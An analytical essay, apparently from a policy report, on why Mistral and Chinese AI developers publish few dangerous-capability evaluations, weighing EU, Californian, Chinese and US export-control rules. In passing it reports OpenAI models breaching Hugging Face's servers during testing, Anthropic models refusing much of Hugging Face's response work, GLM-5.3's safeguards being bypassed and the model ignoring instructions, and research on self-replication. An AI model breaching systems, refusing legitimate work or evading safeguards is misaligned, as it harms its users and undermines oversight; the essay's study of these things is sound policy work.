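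The company first writes a framework that sets how much risk it will accept. It then tests the model, estimates each risk and compares the result with those limits. Under one measure quoted by the Future of Life Institute (2025), signatories base the decision to develop, release or use a model on whether its systemic risks are acceptable. They also name who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. Other provisions, which the Future of Life Institute (2025) compared with companies' existing policies, require companies to maintain safety measures throughout the model's life and protect its weights from theft. Under the Code, the company records all this in a Model Report for each model.

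This document goes to the EU's AI Office, unlike the model reports that developers put on their websites. Signatories have to publish summaries of their frameworks and Model Reports only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive details. A European company could therefore comply fully with the Code while the public sees very little, which is also the effect of Chinese filing.

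Mistral's position is somewhat unclear. According to Europe Alternatives' *Mistral AI*, an entry in a directory of European software, the company signed the Code in July 2025. On a legal page, Mistral classifies Large 3 as a "General Purpose AI Model" and doesn't mention systemic risk. Models with systemic risk are also general-purpose models, so the label doesn't show whether Large 3 is one of them.

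Large 4 has probably crossed the upper threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Mistral trained it for roughly two months on 4,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, according to *Mistral debuts Large 4 ‘Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* (Franzen, 2026). Each chip can perform about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision commonly used for training. At full speed for 60 days, the chips would perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model would pass the threshold if they averaged only a fifth of that speed. Training runs usually do better than that. If the estimate is right, Mistral must give the AI Office a risk assessment of Large 4, even if it never publishes one.

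California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, puts more weight on publication. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for catastrophic risk. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. All covered developers must report serious safety incidents to the state.

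The Californian law defines catastrophic risk as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or does more than $1 billion of damage, through routes such as weapons assistance, an autonomous cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. This narrow definition does not cover harms such as a chatbot insulting people.

The two laws overlap enough for a company to cover both in one policy. METR (2025) published an example framework that marks which passages come from the European Code and which from SB 53. But a model the size of Large 4 probably falls below California's threshold, and many Chinese open models may too, so SB 53 puts more pressure on OpenAI and Google than on Mistral or DeepSeek.

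### Whether the law made the difference

American companies were reporting on dangerous capabilities before these duties took effect. METR (2025) counted twelve developers with frontier safety policies in March 2025, including Meta, Cohere and Nvidia. The European duties for general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Google reported its Gemma 3 hazard test and Meta reported its Llama 4 findings before the duties began. Companies may have been responding to a law they knew was coming, but Meta had a framework even though it refused to sign the Code.

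Mistral's record shows that a legal duty can change little of what the public sees. Mistral released Large 3 four months after the European duties began, and its model card contained no safety results. It published some with Large 4, nearly three months after enforcement started. The law may have prompted this, but Large 4 was also much better at hacking than its predecessors, and Mistral had begun selling it to security teams, who have a direct interest in whether a model can distinguish defence from attack. The law, the model's hacking ability or these customers' interest could each explain why Mistral published a refusal rate for cyber requests in particular.

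The AI Act also applies to Chinese companies, because it covers any provider that places a model on the EU market. Mistral and DeepSeek therefore differ less in their legal obligations than their locations suggest. The practical difference is that regulators can more easily enforce the law against a company in Paris than against one in Hangzhou that offers its weights as a download.

Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee good practice. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve frameworks and found a median of about 18%. A company that adopted every leading practice used by its peers would reach 54%. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta disclose more than Mistral, but in July 2026 expert reviewers for the Future of Life Institute found that all four companies had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds,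 according to Axios.

### What Mistral can and can't explain

In the institute's July ranking, Mistral came last of nine companies, behind DeepSeek and well behind Zhipu and Alibaba Cloud. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East gives scores of 0.33 for Mistral, 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.65 for xAI, all Fs on a scale where an A is worth 4. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) called inadequate safety "a global problem, not a regional one". The grades cover much more than model reports, but they are evidence against the idea that Chinese companies are uniquely careless.

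Mistral and the Chinese start-ups have similar reasons to think their models add little danger. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that Large 4 tied with Zhipu's GLM-5.3 on a test of coding agents, at 41%, while Anthropic's closed Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. A developer that far behind can argue that criminals already have access to something better. The argument is weaker for open weights, because Anthropic can block a customer but Mistral can't block someone who has downloaded its weights. Google still tested Gemma 3 for hazardous knowledge, even though it was much weaker than Google's closed models.

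Google could do that with little extra work because it had already built such tests for Gemini, its closed flagship. OpenAI was in the same position with gpt-oss. Already having such tests may matter more than whether a company sells closed models. Mistral also sells closed models, but it published no more safety information with the closed Medium 3 than with the open Large 3. Developing frontier models had already forced OpenAI and Google to hire people and write tests for catastrophic risk.

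Mistral's size plausibly explains some of its silence but not all of it, since other small developers have published something. Franzen puts Mistral's science team at roughly 300 people, which is small compared with the American leaders but large enough to run a public benchmark. Cohere, another start-up that sells mainly to businesses, published a framework by March 2025. Ai2 reported refusal scores even though it has no large commercial business to pay for safety work.

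Customers may be giving Mistral and its Chinese rivals similar incentives. Mistral's vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that "business continuity" was the main request from customers in finance, manufacturing and other regulated industries, who worry about losing access to closed models. Some users also want fewer refusals. In July 2026, after OpenAI models breached the servers of the model-sharing site Hugging Face during testing, Hugging Face staff tried to respond with Anthropic's models, which refused much of the work, so they switched to an open model from Zhipu. Developers who want such customers have an obvious reason to advertise their models' cyber skills and less reason to publish a chapter on how criminals might use them.

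Mistral's silence makes it less likely that factors specific to China fully explain the silence of the Chinese start-ups, though Mistral is only one company and could have its own reasons. DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu, MiniMax and StepFun are also open-weight challengers, and that position may explain much of their silence. Chinese rules or US sanctions could still contribute, particularly by influencing which results the companies withhold.

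Comparison with a Paris start-up is much less useful for Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Baidu. These are large technology groups with money, cloud businesses and many engineers, so Google and Meta are fairer comparisons. Both American companies reported on dangerous capabilities for open models in the spring of 2025. The four Chinese groups could have paid for similar work, so a lack of resources doesn't explain why they published so little of it.

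## Do Chinese rules explain the focus on content?

Unlike Google and Meta in their home market, Chinese companies must assess a public chatbot's safety and file it with the regulator before launching it at home. The assessment is almost entirely about content. To prepare for it, a company pays people to write test questions about subversion, pornography and discrimination, builds filters, and appoints managers to sign off the results. According to the regulatory explanation, its staff gradually come to use "safety" to mean whatever this procedure checks. When an engineer later writes about safety in a model report, the company has content tests to draw on, but nobody has given it test questions, a pass mark or a deadline for biological weapons.

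### The 2023 measures and the standard behind them

Seven Chinese central government bodies, including the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), which took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 first requires services to respect "Core Socialist Values", which rule out inciting subversion, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, violence and obscenity. Its other duties concern discrimination, intellectual property and fair competition, the rights of individuals, and accuracy and transparency.

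The filing duty in Article 17 applies to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization". The Measures don't define this phrase, but a general chatbot with many users is the obvious case. Providers that discover illegal output must stop it, remove it, retrain the model and report the matter. The authorities can warn providers that break the rules, order them to correct the problem and, in serious cases, suspend the service.

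The Measures don't explain how to test a model. In February 2024, TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, published a technical document that does, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (TC260-003). It told companies to do a specified assessment and submit the report when they filed. The Standardization Administration of China's national standard of the same name, GB/T 45654-2025, followed on 25 April 2025 and took effect on 1 November. Most of its tests and pass marks are the same as in the 2024 document.

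The 2025 standard is formally a recommendation, but it was written to support filing, so a company that ignores it would have to convince the regulator in some other way. Four of the nine companies (Baidu, Alibaba, DeepSeek and MiniMax) are listed among its drafters, so they know its contents in detail.

The standard lists 31 risks in five groups. A company must write a minimum number of test questions for each.

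| Group | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions per risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violations of core socialist values | 8 | Subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography, false information | 50 |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, health | 50 |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Copyright, trade secrets, unfair competition | 20 |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Health, reputation, privacy, personal information | 20 |
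| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Badly inaccurate or useless answers in medicine or finance | 20 |

Some of these categories could cover dangerous requests. For example, a question about making a nerve agent might come under terrorism or harm to another person's health. But the tester would record only whether the answer contained prohibited content. The standard has no way to record how much the answer would help someone make the agent.

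### How a company prepares a filing

Suppose a start-up wants to launch a text chatbot in Chinese and English, using its own model. Before collecting training data from a website, it checks a sample and rejects the site if more than 5% of the material is "illegal and unhealthy", which mainly means that it contains one of the 29 risks in the first four groups. It checks again after collection. Staff then read at least 4,000 randomly chosen items from the finished training data, and at least 96% must be clean. Software also checks at least 10% of the data, and at least 98% of that sample must be clean.

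The company also needs a library of at least 10,000 sensitive keywords and three sets of test questions. The main set has at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks. The minimums in the table add up to 1,130, so the company can distribute the remaining 870 as it chooses. The second set has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history, culture and ethnic groups. This third set prevents a company from passing by making the model refuse anything sensitive.

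Staff put at least 1,000 questions from the main set to the model and judge the answers. At least 90% of the answers must be free of all 31 risks. The company repeats the test using software to judge the answers. It then draws 300 questions from each of the other two sets. The model must refuse at least 285 of the questions it should refuse, and no more than 15 of those it should answer.

These pass marks are averages that count an answer promoting terrorism the same as an ageist one, so a model can pass even if it fails every terrorism question. If the start-up writes only the minimum of 50 terrorism questions in a set of 2,000, about 25 will appear in a random sample of 1,000. The model could fail all of them and still score 97.5% if it passed the rest. A refusal set of 500 might include only 20 questions on terrorism, of which about 12 would appear in the sample of 300. A model that answered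 all 12 and refused everything else would have a refusal rate of 96%, which is also a pass. The regulator could still object, since the standard separately tells companies to refuse obviously extreme questions.

Under TC260-003, the start-up can do the assessment itself or hire an outside assessor. For every provision, the start-up records whether it conforms, doesn't conform or considers the provision inapplicable, and attaches evidence. The company's legal representative, the manager responsible for the assessment and the manager responsible for its legal part must sign an in-house report, although one person can sometimes sign in two roles. Falling short on some points doesn't automatically end the application. The company can explain what it has done and how it plans to meet the requirement later.

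After launch, the company updates its keywords at least once a week and its test questions at least once a month. It also employs people to monitor the service and repeats the safety assessment after important changes to the model.

### Who sees the results

The assessment report goes to the regulator. Article 19 of the Measures requires officials and outside assessors to protect the state and commercial secrets they learn about, but it doesn't stop a company from publishing its own scores.

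The public mostly sees which services have succeeded. CoinCentral's *DeepSeek Calls for Greater Transparency in China's Growing AI Oversight* (2025) reports that China's regulator had listed 302 generative AI services by December 2024, 238 of them added that year, and that rejected applicants often get little explanation. An article from a cryptocurrency news site is weak evidence of how the regulator behaves, but if the report is right, even the companies may have trouble working out what the regulator worries about beyond the published tests.

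CSET's *Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025) found that the standards body often waited months to release the full text of new standards. GB/T 45654-2025 went online on 30 June, two months after it was issued. CSET was also unsure how closely companies would follow the standards while rushing to develop new models. The pass marks show what the state asks for, but a company's actual tests may be better or worse.

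Companies must tell users who a service is suitable for, what its limitations are and what personal information it collects, and must give them a summary of its models and algorithms. DeepSeek's explainer on its models and training looks very much like an attempt to meet this requirement. It summarises how the models work, warns about false answers and explains how users can opt out of having their data used for training. It divides training into "pre-training" and "optimization training", the same two stages as the Interim Measures, and its list of misuse risks closely follows the standard's concerns. Regulation explains this document well, including why it doesn't mention weapons.

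The account does less well with DeepSeek's technical reports, because no Chinese rule prescribes what they should contain.

### What the rules leave out

Neither the Measures nor the 2025 standard requires a dangerous-capability evaluation. The duty to file depends on a service's audience and its possible influence on public opinion, not on the model's abilities or the computing power used to train it. A weak chatbot with a large audience may have to file, while a company can use a far more capable model internally without filing. European and Californian law, by contrast, use training compute to identify the models that need extra scrutiny.

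TC260-003 came closer to addressing catastrophic risk than the 2025 standard that succeeded it. Its general provisions, in Chapter 4, told companies to pay attention to long-term risks, to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself, and to focus on dangers such as malware and biological or chemical weapons. But the required assessment covered only Chapters 5 to 8, so a company could submit a complete report without addressing these points. The 2025 standard has no equivalent passage. It adds checks for backdoors, which are hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, but these checks protect the model from tampering and reveal little about what it could help a user do.

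*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2025) reviews the wider set of rules and concludes that they mainly target content and security harms. It recommends that Chinese regulators require evaluations of catastrophic risk and make developers maintain frontier safety frameworks. It suggests regulators could do this by extending the existing system, which already uses pre-launch tests and numerical thresholds.

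Several rules have changed since then or were changing as they wrote, but none appears to have created such a duty by early December 2026:

- An October 2025 revision of the Cybersecurity Law added general language on monitoring and assessing AI risks, as Zhang and colleagues note.
- Guidelines on emergency response, finalised in September 2025, cover incidents such as AI-generated cyberattacks. They ask companies to prepare for emergencies, but they are guidance.
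- Enforcement became stricter in 2026, mainly because of duties to label AI-generated content and new rules for particular sectors, according to China Briefing's *2026 AI Regulations in China* (2026).
- In autumn 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability. Yablonskaya (2026), in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2 (October 2026)*, explains that providers of generative AI software are liable only if they are at fault, and that developers of more autonomous systems owe a greater duty of care.

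Under the court's opinion, a company that tests for serious harm could point to its tests as evidence of care. But if it finds a danger and releases the model anyway, a published result could help a claimant prove fault. The opinion is too recent to explain the reports from earlier years.

In November 2026, Chinese officials were preparing safety standards to cover AI from development to deployment, along with legislation, according to AiSeek's *China prepares AI safety rules spanning development to deployment* (2026). The reports it summarises gave no timetable, but described the plan as partly a response to the possibility that AI could escape human control. Future filings may therefore look quite different.

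### Weights released without a public service

Article 2 of the Measures excludes organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The exclusion covers a university laboratory and a company's internal tools. The text is less clear on whether it also covers weights that anyone can download, since a download is public but isn't a service in the usual sense.

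A paper published in *Science* in October 2025 describes exemptions from China's filing requirement for AI models. Its lead author was Zhu Yue, a legal scholar at Tongji University, and its co-authors included staff of DeepSeek and Alibaba. According to Xinhua's *China's emerging AI regulation fosters open, safe AI future* (2025), developers do not have to file models that they release on GitHub or Hugging Face or use only for academic work. The paper treats these exemptions as one part of a six-part system that encourages open development while controlling risk. Other parts include specialised internet courts and the gradual introduction of products, such as road tests for driverless cars.

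Zhang and colleagues weren't neutral, because DeepSeek and Alibaba benefit from the exemptions. But the authors also report that they wanted a single AI law to make the rules clearer and more consistent, and CoinCentral adds that they called for independent verification at leading companies. Zhu is one of Zhang's co-authors, so the two papers aren't fully independent accounts of Chinese law.

The exemption weakens the case that regulation explains the focus on content. DeepSeek didn't need the regulator's approval to put V4's weights on Hugging Face, and the accompanying report wasn't part of a filing. Content rules can't dictate what goes into the report, though they can still influence it indirectly through the staff and habits a company has acquired while preparing its chatbot.

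The exemption may be narrower in practice. DeepSeek, Alibaba and most of the other companies also run chatbots in China, and those need filing. TC260-003 also required anyone building a public service on another company's model to use a filed one. A developer that wanted Chinese businesses to build on its weights therefore had a commercial reason to file, even if it had no chatbot of its own. The 2025 standard doesn't repeat this requirement.

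An early comparison suggests that companies differ in how far the rules affect their downloadable models. In 2024 Nancy Yu, writing for the newsletter ChinaTalk, compared how Chinese models on Hugging Face and the versions on Chinese platforms answered political questions. On Hugging Face, Alibaba's Qwen defended the right to mock national leaders, but on a Chinese platform it answered that this depended on the political system. DeepSeek's answers followed the Party line in both places.

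Yu suggested that companies train the model itself to give acceptable answers and also add keyword filters that can cut off a conversation. Someone who downloads the weights gets the effects of the training but not the filters. The test was small, and some models changed their answers when Yu repeated a question or switched language, so differences between platforms could partly be due to chance. But the test shows that content rules can affect a model even when its release needs no filing.

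### Testing content doesn't require silence

Chinese rules explain why companies have content tests, but not why they so rarely publish the results. SemiAnalysis found a safety result of any kind for only 3.6% of releases, although under the standard, companies run well over a thousand content questions for each service they file. If companies' reports simply covered what the state checks, they would include many content scores.

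The missing scores are more puzzling because the standard's 90% pass mark applies to what the model produces directly, before any later processing. A company that follows the standard has a score for the model without its external filters, which is close to what someone downloading the weights would want to know. If DeepSeek reassessed its chatbot when it moved the service to V4, as the standard calls for after an important update, it had such a score and left it out of the V4 report.

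Companies may have political reasons to keep these scores private. Even a pass rate of 94% means that 6% of the answers contained prohibited content, perhaps including subversion. Few Chinese companies would want to advertise that at home, and customers abroad might be unhappy to learn how reliably a model avoids criticising the Chinese government. This could explain why a company withholds its official test results, but not why it leaves out results on international benchmarks for hate speech or self-harm, which DeepSeek did publish for R1.

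DeepSeek's record is also hard to explain by regulation alone. Yu noted that an early DeepSeek technical report described a group of twenty people who wrote safety test cases in many categories and varied the wording to catch evasive questions. The R1 paper of September 2025 included a long safety appendix, but the V4 report of April 2026 had no safety section, even though the filing duty applied throughout and the content standard had just taken effect as a national standard. Stricter rules should have led DeepSeek to write more about content, but it published less.

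Companies under the same rules have also made different choices. Zhang and colleagues cite a Concordia AI survey in which three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from risk evaluations. Something other than the shared rules must explain why those three had published results and the other ten had not.

Chinese law doesn't forbid tests for catastrophic risk. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, a non-profit, published a risk management framework with Concordia AI in July 2025 that covers cyberattacks, biological threats and loss of control. It uses "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" as limits that can stop further development or release. The laboratory has also published research on whether AI systems, including versions of DeepSeek's V3 and R1, might copy themselves to other machines without human supervision.

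The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a government-affiliated institute, has done related work. In November 2025 it evaluated fifteen code-generating models from Zhipu, DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen family and rated two as high risk, according to Zhang and colleagues. One of its concerns was how often people without professional training could get complete attack code from a model. That is close to a dangerous-capability evaluation, and it took place under the same laws that supposedly keep companies focused on content. Both institutes have less to lose than a company with a chatbot to protect, so their openness doesn't prove that a company would feel equally free.

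Developers also focus on content without content rules, as the reports from Nvidia and Ai2 show. The Chinese rules probably strengthen a habit that developers would have anyway.

### Compliance costs and risks the regulator hasn't asked about

Someone who thinks regulation explains the focus on content could reply that compliance uses up the attention companies have for safety. A company has to check its training data, maintain a list of 10,000 keywords, write and update thousands of questions, train annotators, monitor users and reassess the model after major changes. Failing to catch a political answer can delay a launch or close a service. After months of this work, managers may have little interest in an optional biology test.

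This is a plausible reason for the lack of dangerous-capability evaluations, especially at start-ups, though it would be more convincing with figures for how much staff time a filing takes. Labelling offensive answers and testing whether a model can help with laboratory work require different people, so the two tasks compete more for money and managers' time than for specialists. The reply also doesn't explain why content results stay private, since adding a table to a model report takes little work once a company has run the tests.

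Companies may also not want to raise dangers that the regulator hasn't asked them about. A company that announces its model can write malware may invite questions about whether it has broken its duty to protect national security. The filing rules set a 90% pass mark for content but no agreed way to show that the risk of helping with a cyberattack is acceptable, so the company would have to defend its own judgement without knowing how officials would react.

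Regulators have sometimes reacted to new AI risks with quick restrictions. Zhang and colleagues report that after the open-source agent OpenClaw spread through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026, central authorities limited its use in state-owned enterprises and government agencies because of data security. A company watching this could reasonably conclude that publicly discussing its own model's dangers might drive away customers.

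*DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, by Chang and Hsiao, relayed a September 2025 *South China Morning Post* report that DeepSeek had evaluated its models for frontier risks without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues write that the tests reportedly covered self-replication and offensive cyber abilities. The original report relied on unnamed sources, and the scope and timing of the tests remain unknown. If the report is accurate, DeepSeek had thought to test for these risks, even though its V4 report doesn't mention them.

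In the same article, Sarah Sun, who runs the non-profit AI Governance Exchange in Singapore, said that American companies publish risk assessments partly because these help them raise money, while Chinese companies worry that a model described as risky will have trouble with both regulators and investors. The evidence doesn't show how much of the effect comes from regulators and how much from investors. Concern about investors could keep a company quiet even if no official objected.

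Chinese authorities had already named these risks, which also weakens the hesitation argument. TC260-003 mentioned malware, biological and chemical weapons and self-replication in February 2024, and the non-binding AI Safety Governance Framework has since covered similar ground. Companies still had reason to be cautious because they had no required test and no clear idea of what would count as passing, but they would have had more reason if the dangers had been unfamiliar to the regulator.

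Companies may also have influenced what the state asks for. *Move fast, but obey the rules* (The Star, 2026) reports that officials are reluctant to let strict laws weaken companies' incentives to innovate, and that some large technology companies have successfully lobbied for changes to draft rules. Its source on lobbying was Alice Zhu, a Hong Kong lawyer who has represented Alibaba. This doesn't show that companies lobbied against dangerous-capability evaluations. But four of the nine companies helped draft the content standard, so its focus may partly reflect what developers already knew how to test and were willing to accept.

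The disclosures of December 2026 are the hardest to reconcile with the view that regulation explains the focus on content. MiniMax described M4's hacking abilities and DeepSeek published its policy on systemic risk while a duty to test content was still in force, and no binding rule appears to have required either disclosure. Ma's article in the state-run *Global Times* presented the companies' caution as a sign of responsibility. By then, at least, a company could discuss severe risks in public and be praised for it in state media.

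## Does US export-control scrutiny make silence the safer choice?

According to the export-control explanation, a Chinese developer that reports a dangerous capability gives US officials something to quote when they decide which companies to restrict. Praise in the *Global Times* doesn't protect the developer from those officials. This could explain why a company would test for such capabilities and keep the results to itself, as DeepSeek reportedly did in 2025.

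US officials are clearly willing to restrict Chinese AI companies. It is much less clear that a developer makes restrictions more likely by publishing its own safety findings, or that withholding the findings keeps the information from US officials.

### Zhipu and the Entity List

In January 2025, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added Zhipu and several subsidiaries to its Entity List, on the grounds that their AI research helped to modernise China's military. Two months later it added the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, also on military grounds. In both cases, BIS cited no safety test that the organisation had published.

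According to BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), the law allows BIS to list foreign organisations that it considers a threat to American national security and foreign policy, and to do so without advance notice or public comment. Officials can rely on purchasing records, military contracts, intelligence or their own tests. An admission from the developer might strengthen the case, but BIS doesn't need one to act.

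The notice concerns a rule that would extend the restrictions on some listed companies to their affiliates. BIS has suspended the rule until 10 January 2027. If it takes effect, being listed could hurt a large group with many subsidiaries far more than a start-up, so Alibaba or Tencent may have more reason to be careful than StepFun.

### What US officials have cited

DeepSeek attracted attention in Congress soon after it launched R1. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party accused the company of sending Americans' data to China, censoring answers, copying American models and using restricted chips. DeepSeek had written in its V3 report of December 2024 that it trained the model on 2,048 of Nvidia's H800 chips, and people in Washington argued for months about whether that account was complete. Another developer could reasonably conclude that it should say less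 about its hardware, but that is no reason to leave a biology test out of its report.

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US government. It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST and BIS both belong to the Commerce Department, so a Chinese developer could see a CAISI evaluation as a possible first step towards a restriction. CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models on 30 September 2025 that found security and censorship risks, according to MLex's *DeepSeek models bring security, censorship risks, US CAISI analysis finds*.

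CAISI evaluated models from other Chinese developers in 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), dated 8 July, judged that Zhipu's model was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. Its cyber capabilities were similar to those of Anthropic's Opus 4.6, which was four months older, and CAISI called its safeguards and security "mixed". Two weeks later, CAISI and its British counterpart published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Shen (2026) reported in *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* that Moonshot's model scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for leading American models. CAISI did its own testing for all these evaluations, so it didn't depend on the developers to disclose anything.

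American companies and politicians have also accused Chinese developers of distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told the Select Committee in April that Anthropic had attributed large distillation campaigns to several Chinese laboratories, including DeepSeek. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had documented similar campaigns. According to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested in June that GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of two American models, and Zhipu didn't respond to a request for comment.

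These distillation accusations give a developer a reason to be vague about its training data, because disclosing its sources in detail could help an American rival prove its case. Publishing how often the finished model completes a cyberattack would help the rival much less, so the accusations explain secrecy about training better than secrecy about risk.

The concern with chips also has nothing to do with how dangerous a company's models are. ChinaTechNews' *US Congressional Committee accuses China of using smuggling and industrial-scale fraud* (2026) describes a Select Committee investigation into how China acquires advanced AI technology. A company would want to hide the smuggling and fraud named in the title whether or not its models were dangerous.

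### The measures of late 2026

By 19 October 2026, the Department of Homeland Security had issued an order banning DeepSeek's technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). Unlike export controls, which cut off a company's supplies, the order cut off a group of customers.

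The largest new export control took effect on 19 November. Data centres that use advanced American chips now need a licence to provide "significant" computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). The rule also newly requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of concern that buyers there were passing them on.

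BIS (2026) said the rule's aim was to stop Chinese companies from getting around existing controls by renting chips in third countries. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) called it the first policy response to a scandal involving Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Moolenaar's statement in *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (House Select Committee on the CCP, 2026) was also about access to chips. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) says further bills are on the way, including the Remote Access Security Act and the MATCH Act.

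A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee came closest to treating a model's dangerous capabilities as grounds for action. The committees published it on 20 November, after a seven-month investigation into why American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use Chinese models. In the foreword, the two chairmen warn that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, a claim they attribute to an American developer. They add that NIST had called Zhipu's model the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

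Zhipu had issued its own warning three months earlier, on 14 August. It said GLM-5.3 was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its controls, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. The chairmen could have opened their case with that warning, but their foreword relied on two American tests instead.

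Judging by the public explanations, none of these measures was based on a Chinese developer's own safety disclosure. Officials may have used such disclosures without saying so, and the House report has a classified annex. But a Chinese manager would have trouble pointing to a case in which such a disclosure led to sanctions.

### When publishing pays

A company can be sensibly afraid of something that has never happened. Suppose it has tested a model for dangerous capabilities and is deciding whether to publish the result. Publishing pays when

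B > (p₁ − p₀) × L

Here B is the benefit of publishing, L is the loss that a US restriction would cause, p₁ is the probability of a restriction if the company publishes, and p₀ is the probability if it stays silent. The difference between the two probabilities matters more than either alone, so a company likely to face restrictions whatever it does has little to gain from staying silent.

The numbers below are invented to illustrate the rule. The benefit of publishing is $5 million in every case.

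| Situation | Risk if silent | Risk if it publishes | Loss | Expected cost of publishing | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders can't easily test the model | 10% | 13% | $500m | $15m | Stay silent |
| Outsiders will publish the same finding anyway | 12.5% | 13% | $500m | $2.5m | Publish |
| The company is already under restrictions and has less left to lose | 10% | 13% | $100m | $3m | Publish |
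| The result is reassuring | 10% | 9% | $500m | A saving of $5m | Publish |

The answer depends heavily on the size of the potential loss. If the company could lose $500 million, publishing stops being worthwhile once it raises the risk of that loss by more than one percentage point. At $5 billion, the threshold is a tenth of a point. Nobody can estimate political risk that precisely, so a cautious manager might choose silence even with no evidence that disclosure is dangerous. This is the best defence of the export-control account, but it also makes the account hard to disprove.

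Being added to the Entity List may hurt a Chinese developer less than it first appears, because the United States already restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, and the November rule applies to companies based on where they are headquartered. A developer can't escape either restriction by publishing less. Being added to the list still cuts a company off from other American goods and technology, and may scare away foreign partners. But Zhipu survived it. The company kept releasing competitive models after January 2025 and sold shares to the public in Hong Kong a year later.

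Some developers are also becoming less dependent on American hardware. MiniMax writes that "persistent compute constraints" made M4 harder to train, and that it designed the model to run well on chips from Huawei and T-Head, Alibaba's chip company. A company that can use Chinese chips loses less if it can no longer get American ones, but if it is already short of computing power, it may be desperate to keep whatever access it has.

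The last row of the table also casts doubt on the idea that companies stay silent because they fear US scrutiny. If that were the main reason, they should still publish results that make their models look safe. Moonshot could have truthfully reported that Kimi K3 was far behind American models at hacking, which might have reassured some people in Congress. Companies may not want to advertise that they are behind, but that is a commercial reason for silence.

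### What outsiders can learn from open weights

Companies can't stop outsiders from testing open weights, or review the results. For Zhipu's GLM-5.3, the outside tests came quickly.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September, about three weeks after Zhipu had planned to release the weights. On 29 September, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) reported in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that the model could build complete exploits without human help, and that simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests. They work for Anthropic, which competes with Zhipu and has an interest in showing that open models are dangerous.

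Other testers had less commercial stake in the result. The security research company Irregular ran GLM-5.3 through 13 multi-stage cyberattack scenarios, and the model completed three at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an openly available model, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). In separate tests, the model repeatedly ignored instructions. Japan's AI safety institute published its own evaluation on 30 October and found that the model's ability to develop attack code was more than double its predecessor's (日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超* (2026)).

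If Zhipu had said nothing in August, American officials would therefore have lost a few weeks at most. Test results can also be fairly consistent across laboratories. The British government's AISI tested GLM-5.2 and, like CAISI, found its cyber skills similar to those of Opus 4.6, at least on narrow tasks.

A developer's silence hides more in areas that outsiders cannot easily test. A biology evaluation can require specialists and laboratory work, so fewer outsiders will attempt one. Only the developer knows what happened during training, how an early version behaved before safety training, or what an unreleased model can do. Outsiders can test a closed model such as Qwen4-Max only through the company's own service, which can block their requests or change without warning. Export-control scrutiny is a more plausible explanation for silence in these cases than for silence about the cyber skills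 of a model that anyone can download.

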